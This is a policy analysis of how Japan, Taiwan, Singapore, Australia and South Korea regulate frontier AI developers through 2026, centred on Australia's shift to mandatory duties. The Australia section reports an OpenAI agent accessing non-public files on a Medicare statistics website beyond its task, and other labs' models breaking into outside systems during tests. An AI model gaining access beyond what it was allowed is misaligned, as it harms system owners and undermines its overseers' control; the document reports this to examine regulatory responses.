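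The cabinet's refusal to create a new regulator shaped the rest of the law. Existing ministries know their industries and already have inspectors, so it made sense to let them decide how to handle AI in banks, hospitals and factories. A new agency would have needed staff, money and powers taken from ministries that might resist. That reasoning applies poorly to frontier models, which don't belong to any one sector.

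### Critics of a law about principles

The Judicial Reform Foundation, a Taiwanese legal campaign group, told the government in comments on the 2024 draft that rights need legal recognition and a workable system of accountability. The final act leaves most of that to later laws and, as Focus Taiwan noted, has no detailed provisions for enforcing its principles.

Chang thinks the act's biggest flaw is that it does not define people's basic rights in relation to AI, and that the lack of penalties is a lesser problem. He expects its mostly general statements to have little effect. He also doubts that Article 11 can do what Ko wanted. Under Taiwanese law a specific statute takes priority over a general one, so a ministry can't use a basic act's preference for innovation to set aside copyright law. The same rule would probably protect existing safety laws.

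These criticisms mostly concern citizens' rights, copyright and enforcement. A version of the act that answered all of them might still not have required frontier developers to do anything before releasing a model. The government can reasonably reply that a basic act is only a first step, but then the act's value depends on what ministries do next.

### Implementation to December 2026

In May 2026 Premier Cho Jung-tai announced the strategy committee, and NSTC began preparing the first national AI development guidelines. *Executive Yuan announces new AI committee* (Chung, 2026) reported that agencies had until July to assess the risks of their own AI use and a year to issue internal rules. MODA had hoped to publish the risk framework by the end of March, but it only sent a draft to the cabinet that month and released the final version in July.

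The most important deadline is January 2028, two years after the act took effect. By then, every level of government must review its laws and administrative measures, change those that conflict with the act and fill any gaps. Until a ministry has done so, Article 18 requires it to consult NSTC and interpret any gap in line with the act. This may help officials settle an unclear case, but it is a weak basis for imposing a new duty on a developer.

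The risk that experts had ranked first emerged before the new rules were in place. On 3 December 2026, according to 鉅亨網, a cybersecurity institute under MODA warned that attackers had been using AI heavily since mid-year to scan and attack government bodies and companies. It advised companies to expose fewer systems to the internet and fix weaknesses faster.

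## Which shared reasons explain the four choices

Japan, Taiwan, Singapore and Australia took different routes to similar positions, but may have shared some reasons. Three likely ones are that none has its own frontier developer, all depend on the United States, and all want AI investment. South Korea faced much the same pressures, but its parliament passed safety duties for very large models in December 2024.

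Ministers seldom explain a law they didn't write, so much of the evidence is about timing.

### How far local developers are from the threshold

A common rule of thumb is that training compute is about 6 × parameters × training tokens, where tokens are the word fragments a model learns from. The 6 stands for roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters.

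SoftBank's AI subsidiary trained a 65-billion-parameter model on 800 billion tokens, according to SB Intuitions' *Sarashina1-13B*. That took about 6 × 65 billion × 800 billion = 3.1 × 10^23 operations, or 0.3% of California's threshold of 10^26. The table applies the same formula to larger or better-known models, using their developers' published figures except where marked.

| Country | Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Share of 10^26 |
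|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | SoftBank's largest Sarashina | 460 billion | 10 trillion (assumed) | 2.8 × 10^25 | 28% |
| Japan | LLM-jp-3, from a public research consortium | 172 billion | 2.1 trillion | 2.2 × 10^24 | 2% |
| Singapore | SEA-LION v3 | 70 billion | 200 billion | 8.4 × 10^22 | 0.08% |
| Taiwan | Foxconn's FoxBrain | 70 billion | 98 billion | 4.1 × 10^22 | 0.04% |

The 28% is a generous guess. SoftBank's *Interview with Head of Homegrown Generative AI Development* gives the model's size but not its token count, so the table uses the 10 trillion tokens reported for a much smaller model in SB Intuitions' *Sarashina2.2-3B*. The true figure would be lower if the larger model is a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. SB Intuitions (2024) released a 400-billion-parameter model of that type. If the guess is right, the model is above the EU's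 threshold of 10^25, so Japan may already have a model that European law would treat as posing systemic risk if it were sold there.

The Singaporean and Taiwanese models adapt Meta's Llama 3.1, and the table includes only the extra training. Under California's law, a developer who modifies an existing model must also count the original training run. Meta used about 15 trillion tokens to train the 70-billion-parameter version, and including that run brings both totals to roughly 6% of the threshold. TAIDE, Taiwan's government-backed model, is much smaller. Australia has no well-documented large model to compare.

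Adapting foreign models is common in Japan too. *Why We Build Local Large Language Models* (2024) evaluates 35 Japanese and multilingual models, including several that Japanese teams built on Llama 2 or Mistral.

None of these developers would have to write a safety framework under California's law. Their models could still cause harm, because compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do. The compute gap may also narrow. In June 2026 Japan's economy ministry chose Noetra, a new company led by SoftBank, to develop a domestic model with about 390 billion yen in support this fiscal year, according to TechNews's *打造國產 AI 日本政府將金援軟銀「AI 專案」* (2026). A future Japanese threshold could therefore apply to a company the government funds.

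### What foreign laws give a local government

If every frontier developer is foreign, a local mandate can look pointless. California already requires the largest developers to publish their frameworks online, where Australian officials can read them too.

Governments may also fear that a binding law would lead developers to delay their models or skip the country. Google opened its Bard chatbot to the EU in July 2023, two months after most of the world, while it dealt with privacy regulators. In 2024 Meta said it would withhold its models that process images as well as text from the EU. If companies will do that to a market of about 450 million people, Singapore has reason to worry that they would do the same to its much smaller one.

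The British government seems to accept this argument. According to AI Post's *AI 경고 쏟아져도 독자 규제법 선 그은 英* (2026), it declined to write its own AI law partly because it feared losing access to the most advanced models. Britain set up one of the first AI safety institutes, so a lack of expertise or interest is a poor explanation for its caution.

But the risk of delay depends on what the law requires. A developer that has already written a framework for California could send the same document to the Japanese government with almost no extra work. If the government could test a model before release, or block it, the developer would have a much stronger reason to launch elsewhere first. Google's and Meta's delays mostly concerned how they used personal data, which is harder to change than where they send a report.

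A government that relies on foreign law also lacks the information it would need in a crisis. California's incident reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the EU's go to European and national authorities. Neither law requires developers to tell Japan, Taiwan, Singapore or Australia anything. Developers may also redact the parts of a published framework that officials most need. The lawyers who drafted Japan's abandoned 2024 bill warned that developers would deal first with the authorities with legal power over them.

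Foreign law also doesn't give the safety institutes in Japan, Singapore and Australia any right to test models. A developer can comply with California's law without testing in Japanese or Malay, although safeguards that work in English sometimes fail in other languages.

Relying on California is also risky because its law may not last. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws.

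The lack of a domestic frontier developer could even make a mandate easier to pass, since no such company would lobby against it. The EU had very few of these developers when it adopted its rules, but it had a market that companies didn't want to leave. Market size therefore probably matters more than where the developers are based, and it explains Singapore's choice best and Japan's worst.

The governments said little about this. Singapore came closest to addressing it when its digital minister contrasted countries that build frontier models with Singapore's emphasis on using them. The claim that Singapore is too small to impose rules comes mainly from commentators. In Japan, the government's advisers saw the dominance of foreign suppliers as a reason to ensure that any rules covered those companies.

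### American pressure and the dates

At the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry" and objected to foreign governments tightening rules on American technology companies. The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's declaration, while Japan, Singapore and Australia signed it. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries with digital taxes or regulations that he considered discriminatory. The threat to limit chip exports would especially worry any government that wanted data centres.

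US government pressure over digital rules is well documented. The evidence that it changed these four AI policies is much weaker, and the dates rule out some versions of that claim.

| Country | When its position took shape | What Washington was doing |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | May 2024, when its minister said there were no immediate plans for an overarching law | The Biden administration was requiring developers of very large models to report safety tests |
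| Taiwan | July 2024, when the first government draft put duties mainly on ministries | The Biden administration's reporting policy was still in place |
| Japan | January 2025, when officials had draft articles without penalties | Trump returned to office that month and revoked Biden's order; the Paris speech came in February |
| Australia | December 2025, when its plan left out the mandatory guardrails | The Trump administration had threatened countries over digital regulation for most of the year |

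Trump's trade policy can't explain where Singapore's and Taiwan's policies came from. It might have discouraged both governments from changing their policies in 2025, but Taiwan's bill had no duties on frontier developers to remove. In Japan, Trump's election in November 2024 may have influenced officials as they worked on the bill, but they had settled its basic form before Vance spoke, and the government sent it to parliament before the tariffs of April 2025.

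Australia fits the theory best because it dropped guardrails it had already proposed, but even there only the timing suggests a link. Opponents of the guardrails publicly cited duplication, uncertainty and productivity, and politicians could easily repeat the Productivity Commission's A$116 billion estimate of AI's benefits.

These governments were also willing to regulate American companies on other subjects. Australia's ban on social media accounts for children under 16 took effect eight days after the government published its AI plan. Japan's law on competition in smartphone software, aimed at Apple and Google, took full effect the same month. In September, Singapore had ordered Meta to act against scams. Ministers may have avoided disputes with Washington over AI so that they could pursue rules voters cared about more. This explanation is plausible but hard to check.

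### What the trade documents cover

The clearest American complaints have been about digital rules other than AI laws. In its annual reports on trade barriers, the US Trade Representative has objected to Australia's scheme that makes platforms pay news publishers. A joint US–South Korean fact sheet of November 2025 included a promise that American digital companies would not face unnecessary barriers, with network fees and platform regulation given as examples. That wording is broad enough to cover an AI law, but South Korea brought its AI law into force two months later.

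Japan and the United States signed a technology memorandum in October 2025 that favoured "pro-innovation" AI policy. The memorandum might make a later Japanese government more reluctant to regulate, but it came five months after the AI Promotion Act. Taiwan and the United States announced a trade deal in January 2026, after Taiwan's legislature passed its AI act. Australia and the United States signed a critical minerals agreement in October 2025, which is at most indirect evidence about AI policy.

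Some official American writing treats Asian AI rules as a routine compliance matter. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* advises American companies to check whether the Korean law applies to them before they launch, and describes the country as still attractive. The agency helps exporters sell, so its advice doesn't show that trade negotiators were equally unconcerned.

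Ordinary contact has also been common. For example, Taiwan's digital minister met officials and large technology companies in Washington in 2026 to discuss AI and cybersecurity, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan digital minister discusses AI, cybersecurity during U.S. visit* (2026). This meeting is not evidence of pressure, and it took place months after Taiwan's act came into force.

### Europe's delays

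The EU gave cautious governments, such as Australia's and Taiwan's, another reason to wait when it moved to loosen the AI rules they might have copied. In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it would withdraw a proposed law on AI liability, and in November it proposed postponing its rules on high-risk uses.

This argument applied poorly to frontier developers, because the Commission did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models. The Commission's November proposal could have influenced Australia, which published its plan about two weeks later, but it came too late to influence Japan's act or Taiwan's basic design.

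### Washington's firmer line from June 2026

American policy then changed, which made a framework mandate look less provocative. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes these events and argues that they amount to licensing in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

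After that, the US government would have found it harder to argue that asking for a safety plan was an attack on innovation. It could still object to foreign governments asking for one, because a country that wants early access to a model for its own security agencies may not want other governments to have the same access.

The export controls also undermined the hope that light regulation at home secures access to the best models, because a country with no AI rules at all would have been just as exposed to a decision made in Washington. On 16 July South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, told ministers to prepare as if access to Anthropic's Mythos would be cut off, according to *李대통령 "미토스 접근 막힌다고 보고 대비해야"* (서, 2026). He compared depending on it to letting someone else guard your front door, when that person might get annoyed, throw it open and walk away.

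### Whether AI rules deter investment

Governments were most open about the third reason. Japan justified its act by pointing to its low AI investment and use, and Australia's economic advisers warned that rules for the whole economy could leave the country behind. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, similarly argues that differences between national rules discourage AI investment, according to 심 (2026), in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*.

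AWS has an obvious interest in the subject, and it mainly complains about inconsistency. A government could reduce much of that inconsistency by accepting the framework and report that a developer already produces for California.

The best evidence that digital regulation deters investment is still the GDPR studies that the Productivity Commission cited, but they provide little evidence about the effect of a framework mandate. A prospective investor in a Japanese robotics start-up has little reason to care whether OpenAI must send the Japanese government a safety plan, unless the plan delays a model that the start-up needs.

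Even a large effect from frontier rules could be hard to measure directly. California's law has applied only since January 2026, during an AI investment boom, and the developers it covers were already based in the state or had large businesses there.

The Future of Privacy Forum thinks Japan's light approach is probably meant to attract investment, but cautions that data, computing power, talent and the ease of doing business also matter. It also says customers may instead come to prefer AI that complies with European rules because they trust it more. The fear of losing investment clearly influenced what governments said, but they had very little evidence on whether a framework mandate would have reduced investment.

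South Korea is a rough test of whether an AI law deters investment. In October 2025, ten months after its parliament passed the AI law and three months before the law took effect, Nvidia announced plans to supply the country with more than 260,000 AI chips and AWS promised at least $5 billion of further investment. The law evidently didn't deter either company, though they might have planned even more without it.

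### South Korea's duties on very large models

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Unlike Taiwan's basic act, it puts direct duties on companies. Separate duties apply to AI in sensitive uses, AI-generated content and very large models.

South Korea's duties on large models resemble part of a framework mandate. The International Trade Administration lists the criteria as more than 10^26 training operations, state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights. Developers of models that meet these criteria must identify, assess and reduce risks. According to Baker Botts, a draft of the detailed rules called for safety measures throughout a system's life and required developers to submit the results. The Korean government would therefore get reports that Japan and Australia don't get under foreign law, though this duty wouldn't require developers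 to publish them.

South Korean officials described these duties as a world first, according to Jie (2026), in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. That description overstates their novelty, because the EU's duties on general-purpose models were already in force and had a lower threshold. Jie also reported the government's view that no existing model, in South Korea or abroad, met the Korean criteria, so the duties applied to nobody in January 2026.

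South Korea's fines are small, with a maximum of 30 million won (about $20,300), roughly a fiftieth of California's. The smallest company that would need a framework in California, with annual revenue of $500 million, takes in the maximum Korean fine in about 21 minutes. Jie reported that companies are fined only if they ignore an order to correct a breach. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) also lists refusing an inspection and failing to appoint a local representative as grounds for a fine.

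The requirement to appoint a local representative may be more useful than the fines. It applies to foreign AI companies without a Korean office if they have total revenue of at least 1 trillion won, AI revenue of at least 10 billion won, or an average of a million daily users in South Korea. OpenAI and Google would both need a representative, according to Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives*. A representative gives officials someone to contact and hold responsible, which Japan's administrative guidance lacks when a developer has no office in Japan.

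IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar no bite* criticises the high limits for sparing all but the largest technology companies, and calls the whole system "largely an empty shell". The criticism of the limits is reasonable for hiring software, which small firms can make and misuse, but weaker for frontier models, because the largest companies train them.

### Why South Korea legislated, and how far it went

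South Korea's National Assembly passed the act on 26 December 2024, before Trump returned to office, so it did not have to defy his administration. But the government kept the law through a year of tariff negotiations. Kim Kyeong-man, a deputy minister responsible for AI policy, said the law had passed because the country needed a foundation for further discussion, not because it was perfect. He also said people should be able to use AI with trust, and Japanese and Australian ministers made similar arguments for their own policies.

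South Korea's example fits better with the idea that small markets, American pressure or worries about investment lead to weak duties on frontier developers than with the idea that they rule such duties out. The high threshold, low fines and long grace period made the law easier for companies to accept, and officials said openly that they wanted to reduce the burden on business. There is no comparable record of Washington asking for any of these terms.

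South Korea's government still sees itself as catching up. In September 2026 the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said that slowing down means something completely different for a country in the lead than for one chasing it, according to 박 (2026) in *배경훈 부총리 “AI 속도조절 'No'…빠르고 더 안전하게 프론티어까지”*. He wanted to press the accelerator boldly and have brakes that worked. The government plans to spend less than 30 billion won on AI safety and trust and more than 6 trillion won on performance and infrastructure, as 박 (2026) reported in *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차*.

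That money could eventually help a company grow large enough for the act to cover it. In July, Bae told the president that each company in the national model project had 753 of Nvidia's B200 chips, and that about 10,000 might be enough to match Mythos. A B200 can perform roughly 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second at a precision common in training. If a developer used 40% of that capacity, 753 chips would need nearly five years to reach 10^26 operations, while 10,000 would need a little over four months. South Korea might then have to enforce the act's safety duties against a developer it had subsidised.

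Enforcement has barely begun in South Korea. The government promised a grace period of at least a year without investigations or fines, except in serious cases such as loss of life or human-rights violations. In November 2026 Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee, said it was still unclear who had which duties, according to ZDNet Korea's *어디까지 고영향 AI인가* (2026). In December the Korea Enterprises Federation asked the government to extend the grace period beyond January 2027, arguing that officials had not finished the detailed criteria, as Electronic Times reported in *경총 “AI 기본법 제재 유예 더 늘려야”* (2026).

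Legislators introduced nine bills to amend the act between 22 June and 3 August 2026, according to 안 (2026) in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지*. One, from the opposition member Kim Sung-won and colleagues, would go further than the current act by letting the state designate and manage models that could seriously threaten national security or public safety. Others would ease rules on labelling AI-generated content. In November the national AI strategy committee adopted guidance that favours amending the basic act or other existing laws over writing new ones, as 박 (2026) reported in *기본법 우선 등 'AI 입법 프레임워크' 나왔다*. Kim's bill would fit that approach because it would amend a law that already covers very large models.

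## Australia returns to mandatory duties, 2026

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised "clear, consistent and mandatory" AI rules on 15 July 2026, seven months after his government published a plan that relied on existing laws. His government then learned that an OpenAI agent had broken into a website for Medicare, Australia's universal healthcare system. On 10 November, Albanese announced six duties for frontier developers and a regulator to enforce them.

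The new duties target frontier developers because of the break-in, but the government did not know about it in July, so it was not the reason Australia returned to binding rules.

### The speech and the Office of AI

The July promise was for a set of "Australian Standards for AI". In *AI in Australia's interests*, a speech at the University of Sydney, Albanese (2026) described them mostly in terms of data centres and copyright. Large new data centres would have to underwrite new power supply, pay for their connection to the grid and supply at least as much energy as they take. Writers, musicians and journalists would keep control over whether AI companies could train on their work. Albanese did not propose that developers test their models, report incidents or publish safety frameworks.

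He did argue that Australia could set terms for AI companies. His example was the ban on social media accounts for children under 16. Opponents had called it too late and too hard to implement, but more than 20 countries had copied it or were copying it. He thought Australia had even more bargaining power over AI, because the industry needs land, energy and computing power. This is true of a company that wants to build a data centre near Sydney, but one that only sells access to its model over the internet needs much less from Australia.

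Albanese set up the Office of AI the same day, inside his own department, to coordinate the design of the standards. He said the government had until then responded to AI "issue-by-issue, sector by sector". That fairly described the existing-law approach, which had left no department responsible for general-purpose models. The new office could take on that responsibility, although it began with a bill largely about data centres.

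Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* called the speech a significant change of policy. The change was significant, but in July it did not yet cover how developers test their models.

### Five consumer safety priorities

Five days later, six ministers issued the Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities*:

- a digital duty of care, which would require AI companies to build in safety and deal with likely harms in advance
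- a second round of privacy reform
- AI safety at work, through an existing forum on AI and employment
- options in consumer law for problems such as surveillance pricing, where a shop uses personal data to decide what to charge someone, and AI agents that buy things for people
- a framework for automated decisions by federal agencies

These rules mainly govern how AI is used. The duty of care comes closest to covering a frontier developer, but the communications minister leads it, and it will probably deal with harms to users, such as a chatbot that encourages self-harm. It seems poorly suited to a model that harms people who never used it.

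The announcement mentioned frontier safety only as research. The AI Safety Institute had started testing frontier systems and set up research partnerships with CSIRO, the national science agency, including on alignment. It had also finished a project with the Gradient Institute on risks that arise when many AI agents interact.

Henry Fraser, a legal scholar at Queensland University of Technology, thought a joint press release would not be enough to overcome the government's record of delay and fragmentation. He pointed out that the government had abandoned the mandatory guardrails with almost no explanation, after two and a half years of consultation and expert advice. Parliament appointed a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 20 August, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026).

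### What the OpenAI agent reached

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the break-in, drawing on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website that the agency Services Australia runs.

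The website holds statistics on matters such as Medicare spending, not patients' records. The agent opened both public and non-public files, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), at which Albanese disclosed the incident. OpenAI told Services Australia that the model had read parts of internal program files and settings, but that OpenAI had found no evidence that the model accessed personal information, patient records or credentials. Albanese also said in September and again in November that no personal details appeared to have been involved.

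| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the Medicare website |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident internally |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms that the website has a vulnerability |
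| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the National Cyber Security Coordinator find out |
| 24 September | Albanese tells the public |

Albanese dated the access to 18 June, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). Time zones probably explain the difference, because it was still 18 June in California when the agent gained access.

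OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell Australia about the incident after recording it. The government then took nine days to tell its own AI Safety Institute, the only public body responsible for examining frontier models as a whole. A legal deadline for developers would have shortened only the first delay.

On 2 October, ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026) reported that OpenAI had disclosed a hack beyond the one on the Medicare website. By November, the number of affected government systems had reached four, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), a blog post that draws on the Guardian and Reuters.

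In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and for its handling of the response. It said the access had happened during internal training and evaluation.

### Other break-ins during tests

The Medicare case was one of several in 2026. In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, warned that OpenAI models had entered Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share AI models, during a test of the models' hacking ability. Anthropic later disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, September 2026). Meta and Google confirmed similar cases.

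### What existing law could do about it

The Medicare incident was an early test of the National AI Plan's reliance on existing laws, and the laws did not do well.

OpenAI will not face criminal penalties, according to the Guardian's report as summarised by Bot Mutiny, although several Australian AI experts had called for a prosecution. Australia's main offence of unauthorised access to data applies to a person who intends to gain access and knows it is unauthorised. OpenAI said the incident was unintentional, and an AI agent is not a person a court can convict. When a reporter asked Albanese whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law, he did not answer directly.

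Reporting rules had a similar gap. Australia's data breach law requires an organisation that holds personal information to report a serious leak of it. OpenAI had got into someone else's website, and no personal information seems to have leaked. California's frontier law, which excludes most harmless incidents, would probably not have required a report either. OpenAI was therefore free to choose when and how it told Australia.

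The government evidently had doubts about its laws by then. On the day Albanese disclosed the incident, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet published the *Terms of Reference* for a rapid review. The review was to consider whether current offences, liabilities and penalties were sufficient to deter such incidents. It would also inform the AI standards that Albanese had announced in July, and the government could add duties on frontier developers to the bill for those standards.

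### The rapid review

PM&C carried out the review with the National Cyber Security Coordinator, the Australian Signals Directorate, the AI Safety Institute and Services Australia. On 10 November the government published the review's 18 recommendations and accepted them all, but withheld the full text. Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. The department later published the full text as *Rapid review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*.

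PM&C found that OpenAI had cooperated constructively after the first email, but the timing and method of its disclosure were inadequate. PM&C also argued that because the market rewards developers for building more capable systems quickly, regulation should create equally strong incentives for safety, with "meaningful consequences for harmful conduct".

The National AI Plan had left each agency to look for gaps in its own field. PM&C started with developers' incentives, an approach that can reveal a gap even when no agency has received a complaint.

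Four of the recommendations concern relations with developers:

- Recommendation 1 is to exchange more information with frontier developers, possibly including staff secondments.
- Recommendation 2 is to encourage them to set up research, training and safety work in Australia, to give the government more leverage.
- Recommendation 3 is to consider mandatory AI safety reporting with time limits, covering misaligned behaviour (when a model acts against its developer's intentions) as well as cyber incidents.
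- Recommendation 4 is to explore ways to support timely reporting, including of near misses, for example by protecting companies that disclose them.

Recommendation 8 concerns criminal law. PM&C also found that the government's procedures for cyber incidents were well designed for malicious attackers but not for an event like this one, and that officials were slow to consider what it meant for policy. PM&C wanted technical agencies to share information faster, and it wanted agencies to replace old technology and connect fewer systems to the internet.

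Accepting a recommendation to "consider" something commits a government to very little. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) pointed out that the recommendations create no reporting duty and set no start date. But on the same day, Albanese announced that incident notification would be mandatory, which went further than the reviewers had asked.

### The six duties

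The proposed law would apply to frontier AI companies operating in Australia. EconoTimes reports that the government defines these as developers of the most technologically advanced models. The government has not announced a computing or revenue threshold, so only the most prominent companies can be fairly sure that the law would cover them. It is also unclear whether a developer with no Australian office would count as "operating" in the country.

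The table pairs each of the six duties with the closest of the ten guardrails proposed in 2024. The list of duties comes from Bot Mutiny, which drew it from the Guardian's report.

| Duty announced in November 2026 | Closest guardrail from 2024 | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Keep security controls at every stage of development and deployment | Security and data | No mention of data quality or origin |
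| Identify and manage serious risks from models | Risk management | Limited to serious risks |
| Notify the government rapidly of incidents | None | New |
| Allow independent evaluation of models | Testing; conformity assessment | Requires access for outside evaluators |
| Maintain and publish safety and security frameworks | Accountability | Concerns safety and security, not general AI governance |
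| Respond to updated standards and rules as technology changes | None | New |

The duty to maintain and publish safety and security frameworks makes this a framework mandate. California's law also requires developers to follow their frameworks, but the Australian duty, as listed, does not. The bill may well add this requirement. If it doesn't, the regulator would have to rely on the separate duty to manage serious risks and show that a company had managed a risk badly, not just that it had failed to follow its framework.

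Independent evaluation is the most demanding of the six. Under the National AI Plan, the AI Safety Institute could test only public models and those that developers agreed to share. Companies would now have to allow it to carry out independent assessments, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). In California, a developer can comply by describing how it uses outside assessors.

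The effect of testing would depend largely on when the institute could test a model and what would happen if it found something dangerous. Testing after release would place little burden on a developer. If the institute had to finish testing before release, the developer might launch the model later in Australia than elsewhere. The government has not said whether it intends testing to happen before or after release.

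A new AI safety regulator would enforce the duties, with technical help from the institute. Albanese promised "significant penalties" but gave no amounts. He called Australia a "first mover", The Straits Times reported. California, New York, the EU and South Korea had already passed laws on advanced models, although mandatory independent evaluation would go further than California's or New York's laws.

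Sources differ on how firm the list is. According to Xinhua, Albanese said the standards "will require" companies to allow evaluation, keep security controls and report incidents. Bot Mutiny, following the Guardian, describes all six as obligations the government would consider. Ministers seem committed to the package, but the details could change before the bill reaches parliament.

### How the duties would have applied in June

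A reporter asked Albanese whether the Medicare incident would have breached the proposed laws, and he did not answer directly either. The answer would depend on how the government drafts the laws.

The proposed duty on security controls is the most obviously relevant. It applies at every stage of development, so it would have covered this internal agent, unlike a rule that began at release. A regulator could have asked OpenAI why an agent without the usual safeguards could reach government websites. The published framework might have helped too, if it included promises about internal use.

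The notification duty would depend on what counts as an incident and when the clock starts. New York's law has a 72-hour deadline. If Australia adopted the same deadline, counted from OpenAI's internal record of the incident, the notice would have been due by 15 August at the latest, but OpenAI sent it on 10 September. If Australia's law covered only incidents that caused serious harm, OpenAI might not have had to report this one. Recommendation 3's reference to misaligned behaviour suggests a broader definition than California's.

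Independent evaluation might not have helped, because an institute that tests models shortly before release could easily miss an internal agent that the developer never plans to release.

### What returned from 2024 and what did not

The new duties bring back the parts of the 2024 package that suited frontier developers. They leave out the guardrails on human oversight, notices to users, the right to challenge decisions, record-keeping and sharing information along the supply chain. Some of these may return in another form. For example, the framework for automated decisions could let people contest a federal agency's decision, but it would not bind a bank.

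Australia has therefore split the package, as it could have done in 2025. The split answers the Productivity Commission's best objection, that the guardrails duplicated laws on everyday uses, because the six duties would require nothing new of hospitals and lenders. The commission's objection to the missing threshold for general-purpose models still applies.

The government can't really say that the danger was unforeseeable. The 2024 proposals paper discussed loss of control and accidents involving AI agents, according to *Mandatory Guardrails*, a commentary on the consultation by a safety group that supported meaningful obligations on frontier developers. The Medicare incident was a fairly harmless example of a risk that officials had described before the government dropped the guardrails.

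### A possible criminal offence

Recommendation 8 is that the Attorney-General's Department consider a new "failure to prevent" offence, criminal penalties for "egregious regulatory non-compliance", or both. A company would commit the new offence if it developed a model that engages in harmful conduct and did not take reasonable steps to prevent the harm.

Prosecutors would then not have to prove that anyone at the company intended the model to break in. Australia has had a comparable offence for foreign bribery since 2024, under which a company is liable for bribes paid by its associates unless it had adequate procedures to prevent them. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to claim they "didn't know the computer was loaded", according to Information Age.

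Such an offence could also make the published frameworks more important. A company that had followed a good framework would have evidence that it took reasonable steps, while one that had skipped its own tests would struggle to show that it had. The offence might also give companies a reason to promise less, as California's law does.

Criminal liability could discourage the openness that PM&C wants, because a developer that finds a break-in by its own model will be more reluctant to report it if the report could lead to prosecution. Recommendation 4 partly addresses this by suggesting protections modelled on Australia's "limited use" rules, which restrict how officials can use information that a company provides about a cyber incident. The government would have to decide how far those protections go when the reporting company also caused the incident.

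AI researcher Toby Walsh supports criminal liability for the people in charge of AI companies, arguing that the companies are so wealthy that "it's almost impossible to fine them enough". California's low maximum fine supports his point, but Australia could set its fines as a share of revenue, as the EU does.

### Responses from developers, unions and others

Before the duties were announced, OpenAI tried to repair relations by promising money for Australian cyber defences and a local response task force, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026). PM&C recommended that the government work with the task force. On 6 October, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, appeared before Australian lawmakers, and the company admitted that it had botched its handling of the incident, according to The Straits Times'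 *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic have also called for global defences against AI threats. These would be useful, but they would take years to negotiate and are no reason for Australia to delay a reporting rule.

The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked who would do the testing. It wanted the government to set capability requirements for the people who evaluate models and investigate incidents. Finding these people is a practical problem because the AI Safety Institute would compete for them with the companies it tests.

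Unions and creative groups had focused on copyright. SBS reported that some creative groups had feared weaker protection after it emerged that Anthropic had lobbied the government to clarify copyright law in exchange for A$21.6 billion of investment. The media and arts union MEAA and two music rights bodies welcomed Albanese's promise in July that artists would keep control of their work. Greenpeace objected that data centres would face no binding rules until at least 2027. These disputes over copyright and data centres could slow a bill that also covers model safety.

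Many of the business groups that opposed the guardrails in 2025 worried about unclear rules for companies that use AI. The six duties would bind only the most advanced developers, so most of those groups' members have little reason to oppose them. Amazon, which also trains AI models, might be an exception.

### The claim that binding rules attract investment

In 2025 the government's economic advisers warned that broad AI rules could leave Australia behind. In July 2026 Albanese said getting the standards right "will enhance our appeal to international investors". In November the government presented the six duties as a way to build trust and attract investment, according to EconoTimes.

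This reverses the government's reasoning about binding rules, but its aim has hardly changed. In the National AI Plan, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources had also promised a regulatory environment that "provides certainty to business". The department thought existing laws could provide that certainty, while Albanese now thinks new laws will. His argument is close to the one Ed Husic made when he launched the guardrails in 2024.

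The argument is strongest for data centres. A company that wants to build one must deal with federal, state and local governments. Computer Weekly reported that Albanese promised greater clarity, faster approvals and a streamlined way to verify compliance. A developer could reasonably accept strict energy rules in return for a quicker decision.

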